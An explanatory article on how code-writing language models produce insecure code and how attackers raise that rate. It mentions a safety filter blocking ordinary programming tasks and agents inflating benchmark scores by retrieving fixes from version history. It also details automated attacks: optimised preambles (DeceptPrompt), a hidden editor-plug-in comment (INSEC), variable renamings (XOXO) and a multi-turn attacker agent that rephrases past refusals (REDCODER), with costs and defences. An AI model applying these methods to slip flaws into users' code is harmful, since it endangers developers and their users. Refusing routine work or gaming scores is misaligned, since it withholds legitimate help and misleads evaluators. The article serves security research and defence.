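# Prompts that make code models write insecure code, and the defences against them

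## Insecure code from language models and how it is measured

A large language model trained on source code can finish a half-written function or write a program from an English description. When it runs as a coding agent, with access to files and a command line, it can build and change whole software projects. Much of the code such models write works, but some of that working code is insecure, meaning it contains a flaw that an attacker could exploit, such as a missing check on who may open a record. Security engineers classify these flaws with the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public numbered catalogue of types of software flaw that the American non-profit MITRE maintains.

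*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) notes that early studies of coding assistants found about 40% of security-relevant completions vulnerable. That finding led to two lines of research. The first measures how often models write insecure code when nobody interferes, and the second measures how far someone can raise that rate by changing the text a model receives. Text that raises the rate is called an adversarial prompt.

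### One database query, written two ways

Suppose a developer asks for a function that looks up a customer by name. The function has to send a query in SQL, the language of most databases. Here are two ways to write the line in Python:

```python
# joined strings
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '" + name + "'")

# parameters
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = ?", (name,))
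```

With joined strings, the name becomes part of the command before the database parses it. A search for Smith works, but a search for O'Brien produces an error because the apostrophe closes the quotation early and the database tries to parse the rest of the name as SQL. An attacker can exploit this by entering a name that closes the quotation and adds a condition that is always true, so that the query returns every customer in the table. This is SQL injection (CWE-89). With parameters, the question mark is a placeholder, and the program sends the command and the name separately, so the database treats the name as a value whatever it contains.

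The two lines are about equally long, both find Smith, and the request gave no reason to prefer either. A language model continues text in likely ways, and programmers have published plenty of both versions for it to learn from. Small changes to the surrounding text can change which version it writes. In *Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Code Completion*, Jenko, Mündler and colleagues (2025) show a query of this sort that GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, an older OpenAI model, completed with the safe placeholder. Although the model could write the secure version, it pasted the value in with string formatting after they inserted a short comment above the line.

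Habits like these persist in much stronger models. Security experts working with Wu and colleagues read 120 failed runs by six coding agents from 2026. Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) and GPT-5.6-Sol (OpenAI) often reproduced the original software project's code from memory, including its known vulnerability. The Chinese model Kimi-K3 instead treated the written specification as complete and left out any defence it did not mention.

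Farinha (2026), in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, distinguishes capability failures, where the model cannot implement a protection, from specification failures, where it can but leaves the protection out because the requirement was not stated. He cites published results from BaxBench, a benchmark in which models write complete web back ends that are then tested with attacks. Claude Opus 4.5 produced correct and secure programs in 56.1% of cases when the prompt did not mention security, and in 68.6% when it named the weaknesses that the tests check. Because the model was the same, the 12.5-point difference appears to come from specification failures.

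A vaguer hint can also help. When Wu and colleagues added a sentence to each task asking for code free of plausible vulnerabilities, the share of programs that were both working and secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2% for GPT-5.6-Sol, but by only 1.1 percentage points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Most programs still failed even with the reminder, which suggests that the lack of a request for security only partly explains the insecure code. Missing textbook knowledge probably doesn't explain the rest, since Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, found that models answer questions about secure coding far better than they apply the answers in code.

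### Why refusal does not help

Malicious code is code written to do harm, such as ransomware or a program that records keystrokes. AI companies train models to refuse requests for it, and researchers test whether they do. For *Code Red!*, Al-Kaswan, Deatc and colleagues (2025) wrote 509 prompts about malware, copyright violations and other harmful uses of programming, and gave them to 70 models. They graded each response on a scale from refusal, through harmless information and an answer with a warning, to full compliance. They discarded prompts that could also have a legitimate use, because they wanted to see how models handle clearly harmful requests.

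The customer lookup would not have been included in that collection, because the request contains nothing to refuse and a model that refused it would be useless. Refusal training teaches a model to react to the request, while the flaw in insecure code appears only in the answer. A model could refuse every request for ransomware and still answer the lookup request with insecure code. Filters that react to security-related content can also block ordinary work. In tests by Wu and colleagues, Anthropic's content-safety rejection stopped some of Claude Fable 5's attempts at ordinary programming tasks.

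The lookup requires security alignment, which is training that makes a model prefer secure code when insecure code would also do the job.

### Whose words do the harm

In the usual jailbreak, the user is the attacker and words a request so that the model supplies something its developer trained it to refuse. The attack succeeds if the model complies. This standard works for malware but poorly for insecure code, because a user who wants an insecure database query, such as one built by joining strings, can easily write it and gains nothing by tricking a model into it.

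When a third party alters an unsuspecting user's input, the failure is that a harmless request produces insecure code more often than it would have without the interference. Jenko and colleagues built a plug-in for a popular code editor that adds a short comment, hidden from the user, to every query the editor sends to GitHub Copilot. Their attacker has black-box access, meaning he can send queries and read outputs but cannot see the model's weights. He has to raise the rate of insecure code while keeping the code working and adding no noticeable delay, since a developer would soon stop using an assistant that had become slow or less capable.

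In the remaining situation, a developer describes a feature in ordinary words, with no attacker involved, and the wording, or more often what it leaves out, leads the model to write code with a vulnerability. The model has failed if a secure version would have met the request equally well.

Whether insecure code counts as a security failure depends on who asked for it. If a lecturer requests a login page with an injection flaw for a class exercise, a model that writes it has done its job, and a researcher who counts the answer as a failure is measuring obedience. If the same request reaches the model in a comment inserted by a plug-in, the output is a failure, because the developer who receives it never asked for the flaw. The model may see exactly the same characters in both cases, so no rule about complying or refusing can be right in both. The closest it can get is to comply and state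 the flaw plainly, which gives the lecturer the requested code and warns the deceived developer. However, an editor that inserts completions straight into a file may have no place for the warning. Researchers whose test prompts openly ask for a flaw therefore have to state whose request they are simulating, because their failure rates mean little otherwise.

### From outputs to a rate

Jenko and colleagues define the vulnerability rate of a model $G$ as an expected value over a set $D$ of security-critical tasks, each of which allows both a secure and an insecure solution:

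$$\mathrm{vulRate}(G)=\mathbb{E}_{q\sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim G(q)}\big[v(x)\big]\Big]$$

Here $q$ is a task, $x$ is a finished program that the model produces for it, and $v(x)$ equals 1 if a checking tool flags the program as insecure and 0 otherwise. In practice, researchers generate several programs per task, take the share that the tool flags, and average that share over the tasks.

The standard measure of whether code works is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts passes all functional tests. If a researcher generates $n$ programs for a task and $m$ of them pass, the estimate for that task is

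$$\mathrm{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-m}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ programs drawn from the $n$ all fail. If two of five programs pass, pass@1 is 0.4 and pass@2 is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7.

Patir and colleagues use two other measures alongside this measure. For secure-pass@k, $m$ counts only the programs that pass both the functional and the security tests. With $k=1$ this is the secure-and-functional rate, the share of all generated programs that pass both. The second, secure@pass-k, considers only the programs that pass the functional tests; with $k=1$ it is the share of those that are also secure. For security, $k=1$ matters most, because a developer who takes the first answer gets no benefit from a secure fourth one, and many users lack the skill to pick the secure one out of four.

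An invented example shows why the choice of measure matters. A model writes one program for each of 100 tasks, then tries the same tasks again with a defence added.

| | Before the defence | After the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Works, secure | 40 | 38 |
| Works, insecure | 30 | 12 |
| Broken, flagged as insecure | 5 | 2 |
| Broken, not flagged | 25 | 48 |
| **Vulnerability rate** | 35% | 14% |
| **pass@1** | 70% | 50% |
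| **Secure among working programs** | 57% | 76% |
| **Secure-and-functional rate** | 40% | 38% |

The vulnerability rate falls by more than half, and 86% of programs have no detected flaws, but the developer has two fewer programs that both work and are secure. Most of the improvement comes from programs that crash, return nothing or never start, since an injection attack cannot succeed on a program that does not run. The share of secure programs among working ones also rises, because the working programs that were lost were mostly insecure. Of these measures, only the secure-and-functional rate shows the drop in usable programs.

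Wu and colleagues note that even an empty program passes every security test, so they rank models by the joint rate.

Real code can also fail on either security or function. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) describes a task from CWEval, a benchmark of short functions with a functional and a security test for each. The function has to store a user's values in the header of a web response. Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open-weight model, stored them unchecked in all five attempts, which lets an attacker insert extra header lines. When given descriptions of relevant weaknesses, the model checked for the dangerous characters, but in four of five attempts it also restricted the language field to a single language. That code was secure, but it rejected browsers that offer two languages.

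### What each kind of check misses

The discussion above assumes that we already have $v(x)$, the verdict on a program. Researchers get this verdict from static analysers, exploit tests or other language models, and they add unit tests to check whether the code works. Each of these methods misses different kinds of faults.

A static analyser, such as CodeQL or Bandit, looks for flaws in code without running it. It takes few resources to run and can examine a fragment that would not run by itself. It is likely to catch the joined query, where the dangerous pattern is visible in one line, but much less likely to catch a missing permission check, which leaves no suspicious line to find. Patir and colleagues add that coverage varies with the language, the framework and the rule set, and that analysers can both miss exploitable flaws and flag code that is secured in an unfamiliar way. Tests that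 search the source for particular text are worse. Wu and colleagues discarded the security tests that came with one public collection of vulnerabilities, because a program could sometimes pass them by including the right comments. They required their replacement tests to reject vulnerable code even when the lines of the repair had been pasted in as comments.

Unit tests run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Both versions of the query pass a test that searches for Smith. Wu and colleagues describe a fuller case, in which Kimi-K3 had to write an import function for uploaded archives containing YAML, a text format for structured data. The model wrote a 207-line class, compiled the project, and built a test program, which it expanded from 27 checks to 33 after finding and fixing a bug with corrupt archives. All 14 hidden functional tests passed, but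 all four hidden security tests failed because the default YAML parser lets an uploaded file specify which program classes to create, a flaw that more checks of the same kind would not have caught.

Unit tests can also reject secure code. Farinha ran BaxBench tasks with a set of security requirements in the prompt, and some of the resulting applications failed functional tests because they were too strict. One would not start with the 11-character secret that the benchmark supplies. Another required passwords of at least eight characters, while the test registers a user with a five-character password. Farinha was testing requirements from his own manual and attributed the failures himself after seeing the results, so his tally calls for some caution, but the fixed test values are easy to verify.

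An exploit test attacks the running program. Exploit tests are the best of these checks because a successful attack leaves little doubt that the code is insecure. If the attack fails, the test shows only that this attack didn't work. BaxBench runs one to four security tests per scenario and covers 13 types of weakness in total, so a back end can pass and still have many other vulnerabilities. Some attacks also never reach their target. In Farinha's runs, 5 to 11 of the 28 applications in each condition got no complete security verdict, in some cases because the program rejected the inputs the exploit depends on. Two BaxBench scenarios can never count an application as secure, because their security tests are designed to end without a result.

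A language model that acts as judge can read code in any language and consider missing checks that no analyser has a rule for, but its verdicts are the least dependable. Farinha used a second benchmark, DualGauge, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o decides whether Python programs pass their security tests. In two tasks, the code never ran, but the judge read the source and marked every security test as passed. In another, a test requested the Fibonacci number at position 10<sup>15</sup> to check whether the program would limit the computation. The judge marked this test as passed even though the program had no limit and ran until the test system killed it after 60 seconds.

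Patir and colleagues asked models whether code followed given secure-coding principles and compared the answers with a human annotator's on 100 examples. When GPT-5-nano alone judged that a program followed a principle, the human agreed 69% of the time. Using two models from different companies, with a third call to settle their disagreements, raised that to about 80%. This is decent for research, but the human still disagreed with about one in five of these judgments.

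### How often current models fail without an attack

In the newest broad measurement, from October 2026, Wu and colleagues took 150 real vulnerabilities, removed the affected code from each project, and asked agents to write it again from a specification with no mention of security. Each vulnerability yields three tasks: filling in a function, writing a file, and rebuilding a larger part of the source tree. Between 73.6% and 91.3% of the resulting programs worked, depending on the model. Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate of programs that were both working and secure, at 25.1%, and the other five models ranged from 16.4% to 24.7%.

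Endor Labs' *Is AI Coding Safe?* leaderboard shows a similar gap on SusVibes, a set of tasks for coding agents. In March 2026, it listed GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex agent at 62.6% functional and 17.3% secure. Endor Labs is a vendor with an interest in the subject, though the tasks come from university researchers. Endor Labs also reports that some agents inflated their scores by retrieving the fix from the project's version history, and it added a check against this. Wu and colleagues deleted the history beforehand and cut off network access.

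Older benchmarks with shorter or more standard tasks give friendlier figures.

| Benchmark | Model | Works | Works and is secure | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Last Secure Code Benchmark* | GPT-5.6-Sol in Codex | 89.1% | 24.7% | Wu and colleagues |
| BaxBench, 28 tasks in one framework | Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 82% | 57% | Farinha |
| BaxBench, 392 tasks | GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 52.6% | 34.2% | Patir and colleagues |
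| CWEval | GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 84.9% | 60.5% | Patir and colleagues |
| CWEval | GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini in Codex | 96.6% | 91.6% | Patir and colleagues |

Al Mamun and Uddin report that Claude Code with the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored about 87% on CWEval for code that was both secure and functional, but their prompt asked for security, so the figure does not represent ordinary use. Without such a prompt, 29.2% of the working programs from four open-weight models failed the security test.

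Vendors test models on their own task sets, so their scores are on yet another scale. SecurityBrief Asia's *OpenAI AI models lead secure code generation as rivals stagnate* (2025) reports that the security company Veracode tested more than 100 models on 80 tasks and gave GPT-5 a security pass rate of 70%. A pass rate for security alone can count broken programs as secure.

Good models score near 90% on CWEval but near 25% on the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, a gap that probably owes more to how the tasks were selected than to their length. A CWEval solution averages ten lines and the largest tasks of Wu and colleagues run to thousands, but the secure-and-functional rate in the latter stayed flat or rose as tasks grew from a function to a source tree. Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent filling a gap in existing code tends to follow the surrounding structure and repeat the original mistake,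 while an agent with more freedom chooses its own checks. For most of their scenarios they favoured vulnerabilities with long repairs in large projects, so 25% is not an estimate for everyday programming. CWEval has been public since early 2025, and Patir and colleagues warn that models may have seen benchmark tasks in training.

The type of weakness matters at least as much. Across the six models of Wu and colleagues, the secure-and-functional rate was 34.3% for memory safety, where a local check is usually the defence, and 23.9% for injection flaws, which include the joined query. It was 2.4% for server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests to addresses the attacker chooses, and 0.7% for tasks where the program must keep certain data out of its responses. A careful programmer writes a bounds check out of habit, but which data a response may reveal depends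 on the particular application and cannot be determined from the specification or the surrounding code. The one-sentence security reminder hardly changed the last two rates.

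## Attack text found by automated search

The failure rates above come from ordinary requests. Someone who controls part of a model's input can push them much higher, and he doesn't need to know in advance which words will do it. A program can find them by trial and error, in four steps:

1. Collect a pool of candidate texts, some written by a person and some random.
2. Make a random change to each candidate, such as replacing a word.
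3. Score the old and new candidates by how strongly each one pushes the target model towards insecure code.
4. Keep the best candidates, discard the rest, and return to step 2.

After enough rounds the scores stop improving, and the program returns the highest-scoring text. It doesn't need the model's weights or a theory of why a text works, because it only compares scores.

Choosing the score is the difficult part, because a program that rewards only insecure output may settle on text that also breaks the code. The score in DeceptPrompt, a 2023 attack, also rewards working code. INSEC (2025) scores only insecurity and limits damage to the code by keeping the inserted text very short.

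### DeceptPrompt: a preamble for one request

*DeceptPrompt* (Wu, Liu and Xiao, 2023) attacks models that write code from an English instruction. It places up to ten sentences of harmless-looking text before the instruction, either general background on the programming language or a short role-play about someone who wants to learn the method. The text doesn't mention any flaw, but a program searches for a wording that leads the model to include one particular flaw in its answer.

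For each task they first obtained a working, secure program from a model and then edited the flaw into it by hand. In 32 of the 40 tasks they changed a secure piece of code into an insecure one, in six they deleted a check, and in two they added something harmful. The edited program is the target. They divided its tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, into a small group $V$ that makes the code vulnerable and a larger group $B$ that does the job. The search then minimises a loss with one term for each group:

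$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\sum_{i\in B}-\log p(d_i)\;+\;\beta\sum_{j\in V}-\log p(d_j)$$

Here $d_i$ is a token of the target, $p(d_i)$ is the probability the model assigns to it given the added text, the task and the earlier target tokens, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. (In the paper the first sum is a Kullback-Leibler divergence and the second a cross-entropy, but when the target allows only one token at each position, both normally reduce to the form above.) The split matters because a flaw can be as small as a few characters, as in the customer lookup, and those characters would barely affect a single sum over the whole program.

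The search ran for 150 rounds on a pool of 100 preambles. In each round it left the best ones unchanged, swapped sentences between the others, and replaced words with synonyms from preambles that had scored well. It occasionally used ChatGPT to paraphrase a preamble. All these changes keep the text readable, and GPT-2, an older language model, assigned the winning preambles high probability, so a gibberish filter would probably let them through.

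The attacker needs the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens, which is less than the weights but more than a black-box attacker has. A service that returns only finished text gives him nothing to compute the loss from. Wu, Liu and Xiao tested four open models of the time:

| Model | Tasks with the target flaw, no preamble | Tasks with the target flaw, optimised preamble |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 0 of 40 | 25 of 40 |
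| StarChat-15B | 4 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
| WizardCoder-15B | 4 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| WizardCoder-3B | 9 of 40 | 20 of 40 |

Their abstract reports an average improvement of 50%, but these counts show an average rise of about 39 percentage points, to 49%. The zero for CodeLlama is a result of how they chose the tasks, since they kept only those it had answered securely. They also seem to have built the targets from CodeLlama's answers, which may have made it the easiest model to steer.

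Wu, Liu and Xiao queried the model five times per task and seem to have counted a task as a success if at least one answer was both flawed and working, so their success rates do not measure how often a single answer is vulnerable. If the model gave such an answer one time in five, the attack would succeed on about two thirds of the tasks. They also compared the optimised preamble with no preamble, so part of the rise could come from adding any ten irrelevant sentences. The search clearly contributes something, though, because success on CodeLlama fell from 62.5% to 42.5% when they cut the pool from 100 candidates to 40. It fell to 35% when they started from three sentences instead of ten.

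The evidence that the code still works is weaker. The paper reports wrong functionality in 0% to 5% of tasks but describes no unit tests. One of its printed successes, a C function that returns an element of an array, would not compile as shown because it uses an undeclared variable and reads the array's length in a way that C does not allow.

One task was to write a function that prints a buffer and then frees it, and the target flaw was to free the buffer before printing it. The search couldn't produce that flaw because the request fixed the order. It did much better where the request left a choice open, for example between a function that limits how much input it reads and an older one that doesn't. SQL injection tasks also leave a choice open, but the search succeeded on three of four for CodeLlama and on none for the other three models, so an open choice is not enough by itself.

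### INSEC: one comment for every request

DeceptPrompt runs a new search for each task. An attacker would have to know a developer's request beforehand and run 150 rounds of search on it, which makes the method more useful for stress-testing a model than for attacking a stranger. Jenko and colleagues designed INSEC for the malicious plug-in described earlier, which has no time to search while the developer is typing. They compute one short comment in advance, and the plug-in inserts it on the line above the point where the model will continue the code, whatever the request. The comment must therefore work on code that the attacker has never seen.

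The evaluation used 12 completion tasks for each of 16 CWEs, across five languages, with a separate search for each CWE's attack comment. Four of the 12 tasks guided the search, four were used to make design choices and pick the final comment, and four produced the reported result. Each CWE's result is therefore based on four tasks, and the averages are based on 64.

During the search, each candidate comment is scored on 64 completions, 16 for each of the four search tasks. This estimates a rate near 50% only to within about six percentage points, so some candidates survive by luck. Choosing the final comment on fresh tasks guards against this. The search uses quick pattern rules to check completions because CodeQL would be too slow. For the final results, Jenko and colleagues ran CodeQL on 100 completions per task, with queries chosen for the weakness being tested. A manual check of 50 cases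 found that CodeQL's precision was 98%.

The program uses only the target model's completions. It has no access to the model's tokenizer, so it takes its random replacements from the vocabulary of another model, CodeQwen. On StarCoder-3B, attacks that used a vocabulary built for code were nearly as strong as those that used the target's own, while single characters and GPT-2's vocabulary gave weak attacks.

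The resulting comments raised the vulnerability rate by about 50 percentage points on average, and by up to 60, on open models from the StarCoder and CodeLlama families, on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct and on GitHub Copilot as of June 2024. The effect varied widely between weaknesses. On CodeLlama-7B, the rate rose above 90% for more than a third of them, in several cases from close to zero, but barely changed for two because the model already wrote the insecure version most of the time.

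To measure the harm to ordinary work, Jenko and colleagues took standard programming exercises, removed one line from each solution, and had the models fill it in with and without the comment. The number of correct answers fell by less than 22% on every model, and hardly at all on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct and Copilot. These results show that a developer would notice little wrong in everyday use. But the exercises don't involve security, and the researchers ran no unit tests on the insecure completions, so it isn't known whether those completions work. This matters less than it would for whole programs, because the model only fills a short gap in existing code, but the rate of insecure completions is still not a rate of programs that are both insecure and functional.

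The attack is cheap. For the most expensive weakness, attacking GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct took 2.1 million input tokens and 1.3 million output tokens, which cost about $5.80 at the time. Attacking an open model takes roughly six hours on a rented graphics processor, which would cost $6 to $12.

An attacker may not need to query the target model. GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct wrote insecure code in 22% of completions without an attack. A comment optimised on StarCoder-3B raised this to 55%, and one optimised on CodeLlama-7B raised it to 59%. Comments optimised on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct itself raised it to 73%. Roughly two thirds or more of the increase therefore carried over from much smaller models that anyone can run locally. A provider that blocks suspicious series of queries would weaken the attack but not prevent it.

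Attackers can also combine the comments. When Jenko and colleagues inserted several at once, each on its own line, the vulnerability rate stayed high with four weaknesses targeted and was still almost twice the normal rate with all 16. The extra text also leads to more broken code.

### What the search adds to a plain instruction

Jenko and colleagues seeded INSEC's search with several kinds of comments, including requests for the tokens that distinguish the insecure version of the code from the secure one and false statements that the program has already cleaned its input. For another kind, they showed the model an insecure line and had it write the comment most likely to appear above it. On StarCoder-3B, the best of these comments produced a vulnerability rate of about 50% before any optimisation. Random search starting from random text also worked, but starting it from the seeded comments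 worked better than either method alone.

How much the search adds depends on the weakness:

- For a Go program that generates an encryption key, a plain request for the outdated key length made CodeLlama-7B write insecure code every time, and the search left the comment as it was.
- For a Python function that sends files to a browser, the plain request gave 65% on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct. The search kept the name of the unsafe function, replaced the rest with tokens that mean nothing to a human reader, and reached 96%.
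- For a C function that reserves too little memory, no starting comment got StarCoder-3B above 14%. The winner, at 63%, descended from a random string that had not even been the best of the initial pool.

The last case is the one people would be unlikely to solve by hand, because an unsafe function can be requested by name, but reserving one byte too few is hard to request in a couple of words. Most of the final comments mix readable fragments with foreign letters, symbols and emoji. Jenko and colleagues suspect that the comments work partly by exploiting tokens the model rarely saw in training, as some jailbreaks do. Exploiting such tokens can't be essential, however, because a search limited to plain English characters did just as well on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct.

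Further tests on StarCoder-3B show that the attack works well only within a narrow range of settings. An attack text of one token gave the search too few options, five tokens were enough, and at 80 the attack became weaker and broke more code. Of seven places to insert the text, the line above the completion gave the best balance between attack strength and working code. The attack was also more effective at low sampling temperatures, which coding tools generally use and which make a model stick to its most likely continuations.

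### Defences tested against INSEC

Jenko and colleagues tried several defences, mostly on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct. The vulnerability rate before the defence differs slightly between experiments.

| Defence | Effect on the attack | Effect on ordinary completion |
|---|---|---|
| A comment asking for secure code | Vulnerability rate falls from 76% to 62% | Not reported |
| Removal of all comments | Not tested | 89.6% of normal correctness |
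| Ban on unusual characters, after a new search | Rate of 73.1%, against 72.5% without the ban | Not reported |
| Filter for improbable text, strict | Catches over 89% of attacked requests | Under 30% of normal correctness |
| Filter for improbable text, lenient | Catches none | No loss |

The test of the request for secure code strongly favoured the defender, because the attacker had optimised his comment without knowing that the request would be there. The rate was still nearly three times the 22% without an attack. The attacker could also run the search again with the defensive comment in place.

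A provider could remove INSEC's comment by stripping every comment before the model reads the code. Jenko and colleagues reject this defence because it reduces functional correctness about as much as the attack does, and because developers use comments to tell the model what they want. The attack would also survive this defence if its text weren't in a comment, a reason they don't draw from their own data. In an earlier test on StarCoder-3B, they inserted the attack text directly into the code without the comment symbol, and the vulnerability rate was only 6% lower. Functional correctness dropped by 11%, which would make the attack easier to notice.

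The filter measures perplexity, which is how improbable a text is according to a language model. A provider can stop a jailbreak by refusing a strange request, but this approach fails for code completion. The attacker's comment accompanies every request, and real code contains many odd strings, so a filter strict enough to catch the attack also blocks most normal work.

The researchers argued against relying on static analysis as a defence but did not test it. They said CodeQL was accurate in their experiment because they knew which weakness to look for in each task, whereas a developer wouldn't know. They added that many teams configure such tools badly or never run them, and that an attacker could choose flaws the tools miss. These arguments are plausible, but the experiment deliberately used 16 weaknesses that CodeQL can find, so a developer who happened to run the right queries would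 have caught most of the insecure completions.

One of the untested defences the INSEC paper suggests is to warn users when the same string appears unusually often in their requests. INSEC uses the same comment every time, which keeps the attack cheap but makes it easy to spot by comparing requests. An attacker could vary the comment, but would have to pay for each variant and check that it works.

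### Are stronger models more exposed?

The attack reduced functional correctness least on the commercial systems, and in the StarCoder2 family the largest model kept more correctness than the smaller ones. Jenko and colleagues attribute this to how little the attack changes the prompt. A capable model can be unaffected by five odd tokens when they are irrelevant to the task, yet still be influenced by them when both a secure and an insecure continuation are plausible. They conclude that future models may be even more vulnerable.

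The explanation is reasonable, but the conclusion doesn't separate how well an attack hides from how often it succeeds. The paper's figures suggest that attacks succeed slightly less often on stronger models. Comments optimised directly on each model gave vulnerability rates of 80% on StarCoder-3B and 82% on CodeLlama-7B, but 73% on the stronger GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct. Attacks also don't become steadily better hidden as models get larger. On C++ and JavaScript exercises, the StarCoder2 models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters kept 90%, 85% and 96% of their normal correctness under attack. In a test on real repositories, the attack degraded CodeLlama-7B's completions less than those of GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct.

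The closest thing to a replication on newer chat models is also evidence against the conclusion. In *XOXO*, Štorek, Gupta and colleagues (2025) search for new names for variables and functions in the surrounding code, which reaches the model through shared project files. The renamed code behaves the same way. The search tries single renamings, then combines those that most reduce the model's confidence in its answer. Anthropic's interface does not provide that confidence, so they had to search without it for Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2.

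The attack was tested on the Python tasks of CWEval and counted as successful only if the same program passed every functional test and failed a security test, a stricter standard than INSEC's. It succeeded on 50% of the tasks that GPT-4.1 had previously solved securely and on 40% of those that Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 had. The models usually left out a check. After one renaming, GPT-4.1's program still worked but no longer checked for line breaks in a value that it put in a web header.

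Within model families, larger models were less vulnerable or about equally vulnerable. The attack succeeded on 55% of tasks for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Coder and 23% for the 32-billion version, while the rates for the two DeepSeek Coder models were 67% and 64%. The task set is small, so individual percentages are uncertain. They are also worst-case figures, because one harmful renaming was enough for success and the search used more than 4,000 queries per task on each of the two commercial models. The success rate therefore measures how often the search could find a harmful renaming for a task, whereas INSEC's rate measures how often one fixed text does damage on tasks it wasn't made for.

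Comments written by hand gave different results. *Context-Based Adversarial Attacks on AI Code Generators* (Del Orbe, Hastings and Vaidyan, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 wrote no vulnerable code in neutral conditions but did so in 69% and 40% of attacked cases, compared with 23% for CodeT5+ and 18% for CodeLlama. This is weak evidence for the pessimistic view. GPT-4, the stronger of the two OpenAI models, was less affected than GPT-3.5-Turbo, and it was tested in only 15 trials per weakness and condition. Some of the figures also don't add up. A quarter of the trials were neutral, so CodeLlama's rates of 12% in neutral trials and 18.3% in attacked trials should average 16.7%, but the paper gives 13.1%.

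*Hidden in the Comments* (Munir, Quinzan and Roberts, 2026) tested ten open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters and found no clear relation between a model's size and how often it wrote insecure code. When a comment in an unfinished web application described an insecure operation, 77% to 92% of completions contained a weakness. A 3-billion-parameter model had the highest rate, and the 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama had one of the lowest. The comment was also the only statement of what the function should do, so these figures reflect how readily models follow instructions more than how easily a comment can steer them towards insecure code. The rate was 2% to 5% on ordinary tasks without such a comment, but those tasks were different.

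Some of the disagreement may come from mixing two kinds of attack. Greater capability probably helps a model both to follow readable instructions, including insecure ones, and to ignore noise. In the experiment by Del Orbe and colleagues, direct instructions succeeded in 80% of GPT-4's trials, but hints in only 10%. *XOXO*'s renamings are closer to noise, and larger models did better or no worse against them. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) also finds larger models more robust to strings optimised with the model's gradients, although it does not test for insecure code. INSEC's comments are part instruction and part noise, so it is unclear whether larger models should be more or less vulnerable to them. Obedience can also lead to insecure code without an attacker. In *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025), larger open models tended to write more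 vulnerable code when prompts became vaguer, but size made almost no difference when prompts were clear.

There is little evidence on whether attack text found by automated search works on the models of 2026. Munir and colleagues show a single exchange from July 2026 in which DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused a plain request for code that lets user input set administrator rights, then wrote that code when the request appeared as a to-do comment in unfinished code. The comment was written by hand rather than found by search. *SecureForge* (2026) describes a search for harmless-looking prompts that lead to flawed code, but uses them to improve a defensive instruction.

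GPT-4.1, from 2025, is the newest model that DeceptPrompt, INSEC or *XOXO* targeted, and none of the three includes a coding agent that builds and tests its own work. Jenko and colleagues left agents to future research. It isn't obvious whether agents would be more or less vulnerable. A five-token comment is a much smaller part of what an agent reads, and an agent may revise its first draft. But an agent also reads many more files, written by many more people, and any of them could contain the attacker's text.

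## Attacks through conversations, project files and retrieved text

INSEC needs a malicious plug-in in the developer's editor and, like DeceptPrompt, relies on a single inserted text. An attacker can also work without either, by spreading the manipulation over several messages that each look like an ordinary programming question, or by leaving text in a shared project or public code collection for a coding assistant to pick up.

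### Conversations that lead to a flaw

Mo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REDCODER*, let language models work out how such a conversation should go. They built an attacking agent in four steps:

1. GPT-4o plays the attacker. It receives a coding task and talks to a defender for up to five turns, trying to obtain code with a particular flaw. The defender is Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, together with a guardrail, a second model that replaces any response it judges unsafe with a refusal.
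2. Amazon CodeGuru, a static analyser, checks all the code in the conversation. The attacker sees the result and tries again, 20 times per task.
3. The researchers keep the successful conversations, 2,098 in total. Where a success follows a failure, another model compares the two and writes down what changed, which produces a library of tactics.
4. They train a second copy of Llama 3 8B on the successful conversations, so that it learns to write the attacker's next message. During an attack, it looks up the tactic that worked in the situation most like the latest exchange.

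In one recorded conversation, the defender declined a message that mentioned a buffer overflow. The attacker then rephrased this as memory corruption caused by excessive input and continued the conversation.

Mo and colleagues tested the agent on 170 tasks covering 43 types of weakness. Forty-three of the tasks named the flaw and asked for it outright. GPT-4o rewrote these into the other 127, which only implied the flaw, for example by asking for a script that passes a user's input straight to a system call. The table shows the share of tasks on which CodeGuru flagged at least one response. GCG is a jailbreak that adds an optimised string to a single prompt, and ActorAttack is one that works over several turns.

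| Model | Direct request | GCG | ActorAttack | REDCODER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 9.4% | 2.4% | 1.8% | 39.4% |
| CodeGemma-7B | 23.5% | 1.8% | 12.4% | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 14.7% | 33.1% | 8.2% | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 9.4% | 22.5% | 8.8% | 40.0% |

The jailbreaks are weak baselines. They mostly did worse than simply asking, because they push a model to agree to a request, and agreeing does not put a flaw in the code. Mo and colleagues did not compare their agent with DeceptPrompt or INSEC, which search for insecure code directly.

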